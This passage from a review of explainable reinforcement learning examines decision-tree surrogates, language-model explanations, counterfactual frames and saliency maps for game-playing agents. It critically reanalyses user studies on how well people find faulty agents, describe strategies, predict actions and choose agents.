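| Taxi | 74.2 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| Bipedal Walker | 56.9 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| StarCraft II | 94.7 | 97.4 | 86.0 |

Predicting an action from the causal equations requires the extra assumption that the agent will take whichever action goes with the largest expected change in a variable. The tree learns directly from the agent's choices, so its lead isn't surprising. The figures also don't include how often the agent takes its most common action, and they don't measure the accuracy of the network that predicts later actions.

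The tree brings the agent's choices into the explanation, but the causal graph then filters them. In the earlier version of the toy game with a warning light, the tree could test the light instead of the bullet. The light doesn't cause anything, so a sensible person would leave it off the causal chain, and the program would delete it from the explanation. If an agent did rely on the light, the explanation would make the agent look more sensible than it is and hide the fault that an investigator needs to find.

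The template calls a threshold "optimal", but the tree doesn't show that it is. The threshold marks where the tree's choice changes, and the agent may have learned to switch at a bad point.

### From a decision path to a sentence

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, have a language model write the explanation. Their method needs only a record of situations and actions, and users can ask follow-up questions, including counterfactual ones. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, describe the current version, which works in three steps:

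1. Train a decision tree to imitate the agent, using DAgger.
2. Take the path through the tree for the situation in question.
3. Give the language model a description of the task, some sample explanations, the path in words and the action to explain.

In the main test, a medic and an engineer search a building. The engineer clears rubble and the medic treats the people underneath. If the path through the tree only checks which rooms are unexplored, the language model can conclude that the engineer is exploring and ignoring the rubble. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), an intermediate version, also uses the path to infer intent. The tree contains no intentions, so this inference comes from the language model.

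To find out how much the path helps, Zhang and colleagues also gave the language model GPT-4 either a sample of recorded moves or no information about the agent's behaviour. The agents followed hand-written rules, either to explore first ("Search") or to clear rubble and treat people as soon as possible ("Rescue"), so the right answer was known. In ambiguous situations, both rules lead to the same action now but to different ones at the next step. The table shows how often the explanation identified the right strategy, in percent of 20 cases:

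| Strategy and situation | Decision path | Recorded moves | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, distant goal | 70 | 75 | 25 |
| Rescue, immediate goal | 100 | 75 | 90 |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Search, distant goal | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Search, immediate goal | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Search, ambiguous | 90 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, GPT-4 didn't have the path and assumed that any agent in a rescue task would try to rescue people at once, which was wrong every time. Its explanations for the Rescue agents did well partly because those agents happened to behave as it expected. A language model can evidently write a convincing explanation without any information about the agent, and a test on agents that behave sensibly wouldn't reveal this.

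The path doesn't always help. Explanations based on it identified the Search agent's specific goal in only 25% of cases when the goal was distant and 70% when it was immediate, compared with 95% for immediate goals when the explanations used recorded moves. Zhang and colleagues report that explanations based on the path did better in every case except Rescue agents with distant goals, but Search agents with immediate goals are also an exception. They also asked GPT-4 to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation. For Rescue agents about to reach their goal, it was right in 40% of cases with the path and 75% with recorded moves, because the path contains little about what comes after the current goal.

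GPT-4 invented fewer facts when given the path, in all the categories tested. When given recorded moves, it sometimes invented more than when given no information, perhaps because it was more cautious without any. Invented facts had no significant correlation with errors in predicting the next action, so a correct prediction does not indicate that the explanation is free of made-up details.

These tests provide little evidence of how well the method explains a neural network. A tree can copy hand-written rules much more easily than it can copy a trained network, so the first step was less likely than usual to introduce errors. Zhang and colleagues accept that the explanations are not guaranteed to match the agent's real decision process, but they argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful.

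The tree may also match the agent's choices while using different inputs, the path leaves out the rest of the tree, and the language model can add a purpose. In the warning-light example, the explanation might be "The ship takes cover because the alarm warns it of danger", which describes the tree's path accurately but gives the wrong reason for the agent's choice.

The method handles counterfactual questions less well. A path through the toy agent's tree might read "no bullet overhead, alien at most one column away, so shoot". If a user asks what would happen with a bullet overhead, the path shows only that this rule no longer applies, so the language model has to guess what the agent would do instead. Running the tree on the changed input would give the surrogate's answer, and running the agent on it would give its actual action.

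The same check works for the original explanation. If the stated reason for the engineer going east is an unexplored room there, an investigator can mark the room as explored, run the agent again and see whether the engineer still goes east.

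## What people learn from each kind of explanation

Running the agent again shows whether an explanation is accurate, but researchers need user studies to learn whether it helps people understand the agent. In these studies, people receive an explanation and then try a task that requires some understanding of the agent. The four common tasks are finding a faulty agent, describing an agent's strategy, predicting its next action, and choosing the better agent for a job. An explanation that helps with one task may not help with another.

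Most participants in these studies are not experts. Experts would not necessarily do better, since the 46 untested or barely tested claims that Atrey and colleagues collected all came from researchers.

### Finding a faulty agent

Olson and colleagues trained two Space Invaders agents that scored almost equally. For one agent, they masked the part of the screen that contains the player's ship, so it never received its own position. They had tried other faults first, but people could spot these just by watching. An agent that received only half of the screen played only in that half, and one whose input omitted bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers.

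Sixty people at Oregon State University who were not experts in machine learning took part. Each played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent playing a complete game. They then said which agent was malfunctioning, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Next, they looked at 20 situations, ten per agent, each with a counterfactual frame and a picture that highlighted the differences. For each situation, they ticked the objects that the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own ticks and answered the two original questions again.

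Half of the participants saw frames from Olson and colleagues' generator. The other half saw nearest-neighbour frames, real frames from 25 million recorded steps of play. For each situation, the program considered the recorded frames in which the agent took a different action and picked the one where the agent's internal state was closest to its current state.

| Answer | Generated frames, before | Generated frames, after | Nearest-neighbour frames, before | Nearest-neighbour frames, after |
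|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty agent (correct) | 17 (57%) | 27 (90%) | 19 (63%) | 14 (47%) |
| Normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Can't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Named the exact fault | 0 | 18 (60%) | 0 | 5 (17%) |

The nearest-neighbour frames were realistic but often too different from the original. Some contained many more or fewer aliens, and some came from a game that had just restarted. In one published example for the faulty agent, the ship had moved, which hid the fault people were looking for.

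Olson and colleagues report two conflicting sets of significance tests. They first write that people were significantly more successful with both kinds of frame, with p-values of 0.0011 and 0.0009. They then give p-values of $10^{-9}$ for the generated frames and 0.1432 for the nearest-neighbour frames, with which fewer people answered correctly than before. The first pair can be reproduced from the table, to within rounding, by treating the earlier answers as fixed and testing whether the distribution of the three answers changed. For the nearest-neighbour frames it did change, but mainly because more people said that they couldn't tell, so the p-value of 0.0009 is not evidence of greater success.

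These are all chi-square tests, which assume that the answers come from different people. But the same 30 people answered twice, so a suitable test would compare how many switched from wrong to right with how many switched from right to wrong. Olson and colleagues don't report these numbers, but the totals limit them. With the generated frames, ten more people were right at the end than at the start, and only three were wrong at the end. So between zero and three people switched from right to wrong, and ten more than that number switched the other way. An exact test gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.021, so the improvement is significant in every possible case. With the nearest-neighbour frames, the p-value is at least 0.06, so the fall from 63% to 47% may be chance.

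The comparison between the two groups doesn't have this problem, because they contained different people. After the explanations, 27 of 30 people in one group were right, compared with 14 of 30 in the other (p < 0.001). Both groups had the same amount of practice and the same kind of chart, so neither factor can explain the difference.

It is harder to know which part of the explanation helped. When asked after each situation what they had used, people with generated frames most often answered "mostly highlights" (34% of answers), and some wrote that the final chart had influenced them most. The generator's settings also differed between the two agents. Olson and colleagues used an adversarial weight $\lambda$ of 100 for the faulty agent, compared with 50 for most others, to make the changes easier to see. People might have noticed that one agent's frames changed more, which could have helped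 them pick an agent but wouldn't easily explain why 18 people named the ship.

The task also suits this kind of explanation unusually well. In every generated frame for the faulty agent, the ship stayed where it was while other objects changed, so a person only had to notice which object never moved. Huber and colleagues make this point in the GANterfactual-RL paper and argue that understanding a strategy is harder because people also need to know how an object has to change.

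### Describing a strategy with saliency maps

Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested saliency maps on this harder task in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020). They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One got the usual points, one got points only for power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost ate it.

Huber and colleagues showed short videos of each agent to 134 participants recruited online. They varied two features of the videos independently, which gave four groups of about 33 people. The videos either had a green saliency map overlaid, made with a version of relevance propagation, or had no map. Each showed five moments, picked either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that looks for varied situations in which the agent's best action has a much higher Q-value than its second-best.

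After each video, people described the agent's strategy in their own words and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it. Two of the researchers had decided in advance how many points each object was worth for each agent. Later, people saw the agents in pairs and chose which agent in each pair should play on their behalf.

| | Random moments | Random moments with map | Selected moments | Selected moments with map |
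|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects selected (points) | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Right agent chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Satisfaction after the strategy task (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

Selecting the moments well clearly raised the object scores, both without maps ($p=0.008$) and with them ($p=0.00003$). Adding maps to well-selected moments made almost no difference, but with random moments, the score was only half as high with maps as without them. The researchers tested only whether maps would help, and their result ($p=0.965$) implies a p-value of about 0.035 for a test of whether they hurt.

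The written descriptions are slightly more favourable to the maps. With well-selected moments, people scored 1.50 without a map and 2.13 with one ($p=0.088$). Most of this gain came from people who wrote that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. This earned a point for every agent, but it is also what someone would write after seeing a green patch around Pac-Man. The gain may show only that people can describe a saliency map. Counting it as understanding assumes that the agent uses the highlighted area, which Atrey and colleagues set out to test.

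People mentioned the green highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. Some found it hard to follow in a moving video, and others misread it. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good if its saliency was spread over many areas, because it seemed to take more into account, when the agent had actually not yet learned which areas mattered. In their shorter account of the study, Huber and colleagues suggest that saliency maps are easier to interpret for image classifiers, because the viewer only has to recognise the highlighted object. With an agent, the viewer also has to work out how that object affects a long series of actions.

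### Adding forecasts of reward

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward bars, which show how much of each type of reward an agent expects from an action. Each of the 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The researchers then scored each person's mental model, meaning their account of how the agent works. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither.

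Anderson and colleagues' summary of this result says that the combination of reward bars and saliency maps was needed. In the saliency study, however, Huber and colleagues report that Anderson and colleagues found a significant effect for reward bars alone and a marginal one for saliency maps alone ($p=0.086$). The evidence for maps alone is weak on either account.

The pattern makes sense if the two explanations give people different information. A map may suggest where on the screen to look, and the bars suggest what the agent expects to gain. Similarly, when Amitai and colleagues asked people to work out which rewards an agent preferred, they did best when they had both the COViz videos and a breakdown of the expected reward.

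### Describing a strategy with counterfactual frames

The GANterfactual-RL study used the same game and a similar task, but tested counterfactual frames. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people online for each of three groups. Everyone saw five situations per agent, selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the action the agent took in each. One group saw nothing else. The other two also had a slider under each picture that gradually turned it into a counterfactual frame, made by GANterfactual-RL for one group and by Olson and colleagues' method for the other.

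Of the three agents, one played for blue ghosts, one for power pills and one to stay alive. For each agent, people could select up to two objects as most important to its strategy. They got a point if they selected the agent's main object, either alone or with Pac-Man, so the highest possible score was 3.

| | No counterfactuals | Olson's method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 30 | 28 | 23 |
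| Average score out of 3 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.65 |

The group with GANterfactual-RL scored about twice as high as the group without counterfactuals ($p=0.001$) and also significantly higher than the group with Olson's method ($p=0.038$). Someone who answered "power pills" for all three agents would score exactly 1 without having learned anything about how the agents differ. The group without counterfactuals scored below 1, and the group with Olson's frames scored only slightly above it.

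Huber and colleagues also conclude that Olson's frames were better than no counterfactuals, but the evidence for this is weaker. They had predicted that these frames would mislead people, and tested only for that. Their p-value of 0.953 corresponds to about 0.09 in a test that allows for a difference in either direction.

The uneven exclusions are a more serious concern. The GANterfactual-RL group lost seven of its 30 people, and the group without counterfactuals lost none. Huber and colleagues excluded people who wrote nonsense, finished much too fast or never looked at a counterfactual for any of the agents. The last rule couldn't apply to the group without counterfactuals, so a careless person would be more likely to stay in that group and lower its average.

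If all seven missing participants had stayed and scored 0, the average for GANterfactual-RL would have been 1.27, since $1.65 \times 23/30 \approx 1.27$. Its lead over the group without counterfactuals would have shrunk from 0.85 to 0.47 points. If the two people missing from the group with Olson's frames had also scored 0, that group's average would have been 1.10. The advantage of GANterfactual-RL over Olson's method is therefore much less certain than its advantage over no counterfactuals.

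The two methods differ in how often they change the agent's action, but GANterfactual-RL also made smaller changes to the picture, so its frames may have been easier to read.

In a later study modelled on this one, Gajcin and Dusparic compared their own method, RACCER, with GANterfactual-RL. Participants studied two fully trained agents one after the other, with ten situations for each agent in a training phase. They answered questions about the agents' behaviour and preferences, and about their own satisfaction with the explanations. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that counterfactuals designed for reinforcement learning, like RACCER's, help people understand agents better. But the study compares only two kinds of counterfactual, so it can't show how much either one improves on having no explanation.

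### Predicting the next action

Asking people to predict what an agent will do next seems like the most direct test of understanding, and their answers can be checked by running the agent. In their saliency study, Huber and colleagues report that Iyer and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues each tried a prediction task and found no clear advantage from saliency maps. Maps did help people predict the output of image classifiers, but people who had the maps were still right in only about 60% of cases.

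The difficulty may lie with the agents as much as with the maps. Olson and colleagues cite *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the longer account of Anderson and colleagues' experiment, for the finding that people given explanations sometimes predicted actions less accurately than random guessing would. Agents can succeed in ways that make little sense to a person, so someone who expects sensible moves will repeatedly guess wrong. This is why Olson and colleagues asked people to find a faulty agent instead of predict its actions.

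Madumal and colleagues asked 120 people to predict what an agent would do in StarCraft II, and those given explanations from a causal model predicted better than those given two simpler kinds. In a follow-up with 90 people, predictions improved further with distal explanations, which also mention the later action that the current one makes possible. But the agent in this game had only four actions, with names like "build a supply depot". In an Atari game, the agent may pick one of 18 joystick movements about 15 times a second. Many of these movements have almost the same effect, so a person could fully understand the agent's goals and still be unable to predict its next movement.

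A prediction task can also favour some explanations for reasons that have little to do with understanding. People given a rule such as "shoot if no bullet is overhead" can predict the agent's action just by applying it. A saliency map never gives them the answer directly, because it doesn't connect what is on the screen with an action.

Narayanan and colleagues found that complete explanations of a policy generally worked better than contrastive ones of the same or larger size.

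### Choosing the right agent

Someone choosing which agent to use needs to know how well each will do the job. Researchers test this by letting people choose an agent to play on their behalf, because asking people how much they trust an agent measures only a feeling. They often call this a test of appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what the agent can do.

In the saliency study, people who saw random moments without maps chose the right agent 54% of the time, little better than chance. Well-selected moments raised this to 70% ($p=0.014$). Adding maps to random moments raised it from 54% to 65%, though the increase was not quite significant ($p=0.062$), and adding them to well-selected moments had almost no effect. Maps may be of little use to people who have already seen an agent in revealing situations.

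Two earlier experiments, with 40 and 48 people, also support choosing carefully which moments to show. Huber and colleagues summarise them in the same paper. People compared agents that had trained for different lengths of time, and picked the better one more often after watching moments selected by the HIGHLIGHTS algorithms than after watching random moments or the first moments of a game. The videos had no saliency maps or counterfactuals.

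Counterfactual frames didn't help people choose between agents in the GANterfactual-RL study. People compared the three agents in pairs and chose which one should score more points and which one should survive longer. They made five choices instead of six because one pair survived for almost the same time. None of the differences between the groups was significant.

The agents' results suggest why. These are their averages over 50 games:

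| Agent | Points | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Plays for the usual points | 2,036 | 708 |
| Plays for power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Plays to stay alive | 944 | 6,490 |

The agent that plays to stay alive survives about nine times as long as the first one but scores less than half as many points. Huber and colleagues point out that people often expect long survival to bring a high score. Someone could correctly see that an agent avoids ghosts, conclude that it will survive long and score well, and choose the wrong agent. The mistake is about the game, not the agent, so explaining the agent's decisions can't correct it. People could have answered all five questions from a table like this one.

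Whether an explanation is the right tool depends on the purpose. Measuring scores is a simpler and more reliable way to find out which agent scores higher, if the agents can be run often enough in the conditions that matter. Explanations can help when two agents have the same score, as in Olson and colleagues' study, or when someone suspects that an agent will fail in conditions the tests didn't include.

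### Satisfaction

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to what they learned from it. In Olson and colleagues' study, all 60 participants said the explanations they received were useful, but fewer than half of the 30 who saw nearest-neighbour frames could pick out the faulty agent afterwards.

The opposite happened in the GANterfactual-RL study. People without counterfactuals rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5 after the strategy task, although they had the lowest scores. People with Olson's frames rated theirs significantly lower, at 3.20 ($p=0.004$). For GANterfactual-RL, Huber and colleagues report only that people were not more satisfied than those without counterfactuals. Their one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.996, so a test in the other direction would have given about 0.004. The GANterfactual-RL group was evidently less satisfied than the group without counterfactuals,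 even though it learned the most.

Several participants complained about smears and other flaws in the frames. Huber and colleagues also suspect that interpreting the frames took extra effort. The questions may also have meant different things to different groups. Participants without counterfactuals judged a few simple pictures of a game with no obvious faults, and they got no feedback on how many of their answers were wrong.

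For some kinds of explanation, such as van der Waa and colleagues' comparisons of two policies, much of the evidence is people's opinions. Zhang and colleagues report that people found explanations written by a language model as helpful as those written by a human expert. This result needs particularly careful interpretation, because fluent text can be pleasant to read whether or not it is true, and Zhang and colleagues' own tests found invented facts in the model's explanations.

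### 37% against 50%

In the GANterfactual-RL paper, Huber and colleagues compare counterfactuals with saliency maps as explanations of agents. People reached 37% of the maximum score in the earlier saliency study and 50% with the new counterfactuals. The paper also cites 60% from a study of reward decomposition by Septon and colleagues.

The 50% seems to be a mistake, because 1.65 out of 3 is 55%. The 37% is roughly right, because the published points for each object allow a maximum of 7 across the three agents, and the average of 2.55 with well-selected moments and maps is 36% of that.

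But the two studies scored answers differently, so their percentages don't measure the same thing. In the saliency study, people could select three objects per agent and lost half a point or a whole point for most wrong ones, so the total could go as low as −6. In the counterfactual study, a person who chose a wrong object only missed the point for that agent, so nobody could score below 0. Uninformed answers also earn different scores on the two scales. In the saliency study, Pac-Man was worth a point for every agent. Someone who selected only Pac-Man each time would have scored 3 out of 7, or 43%, which is more than the average person scored with or without a map.

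A fairer comparison looks at how much each explanation added to what people achieved without it:

| | Saliency maps | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 2.50 of 7 (36%) | 0.80 of 3 (27%) |
| With the explanation | 2.55 of 7 (36%) | 1.65 of 3 (55%) |
| Gain in percentage points | 1 | 28 |
| Same uninformed answer for every agent | 43% (Pac-Man) | 33% (power pills) |

This makes counterfactuals look better than Huber and colleagues' own comparison does. Their 13-point gap understates the difference because the people in the saliency study started from a higher percentage. Even if the seven excluded people had all scored 0, the gain from counterfactuals would be about 16 points.

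However, the two experiments in the table differ in many ways besides the explanation. The saliency study used videos, and its participants complained that the green areas were hard to follow. The counterfactual study used still pictures, which people could examine for as long as they liked. Saliency maps might have done better as still pictures, and counterfactuals might have done worse as videos. The counterfactual study also used a different reward and training algorithm for the agent that avoids ghosts, and all its agents could choose from only five actions instead of nine.

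The scoring may also favour counterfactuals, because a frame in which a ghost has vanished almost directly shows the object the person is supposed to select. The saliency maps mostly highlighted the area around Pac-Man, and selecting Pac-Man doesn't distinguish one agent from another.

To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign people to saliency maps or counterfactual frames and keep the agents, situations and questions the same. None of the studies described here does this, and such a study may not exist. It should also include a group that gets both, since combinations did best in the experiments by Anderson and colleagues and by Amitai and colleagues.

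### Useful explanations that are not faithful

A good result in a user study doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. The clearest evidence comes from the two Space Invaders agents in Olson and colleagues' study. Huber and colleagues later trained the same kind of generator for these agents, and the agents chose the intended action in response to its frames no more often than chance.

Each frame in the user study came with the message that the agent would act differently in this situation. If the original frames were like the later ones, that message was usually false. Yet 90% of the people who saw the frames identified the faulty agent. They could do so because the frames correctly showed that the ship's position did not affect this agent.

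How researchers define a right answer also matters. Olson and colleagues could be sure of theirs because they had removed the ship from the agent's input themselves. In both Ms. Pac-Man studies, the researchers based the right answers on the rewards they had used in training. But a reward shows what training encouraged, not what the finished network responds to. An agent rewarded for eating power pills might have learned a route that happens to pass them, and would follow it even if the pills were gone. People who answered "power pills" would still get full marks, but for identifying what the training was meant to teach. An explanation that made every agent appear to pursue its reward sensibly would do very well in such a study while hiding how the agent actually chose its moves.

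Perfect predictions do not show that people understand why an agent acts. People who mistakenly believe that the toy agent dodges because of the warning light, which always comes on with a bullet, would still correctly expect it to dodge every bullet in ordinary play. Their predictions would be wrong only if the light failed.

A faithful explanation can be useless. The complete list of a DQN's weights determines every choice it makes, but nobody can learn anything from reading it. A poor result in a user study therefore doesn't show that an explanation is false. The saliency maps in the Ms. Pac-Man study may have accurately shown which pixels contributed to the agent's Q-values, and people may not have known how to use that information.

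A user study could test both properties at once by asking about situations that don't occur in ordinary play. Researchers could switch the light on without a bullet, or remove the power pills from the maze, and ask people what the agent will do, then check their answers by running the agent in the edited game. People who believed that the ship dodges because of the light would get the first question wrong, even if they had predicted its behaviour well in ordinary play.
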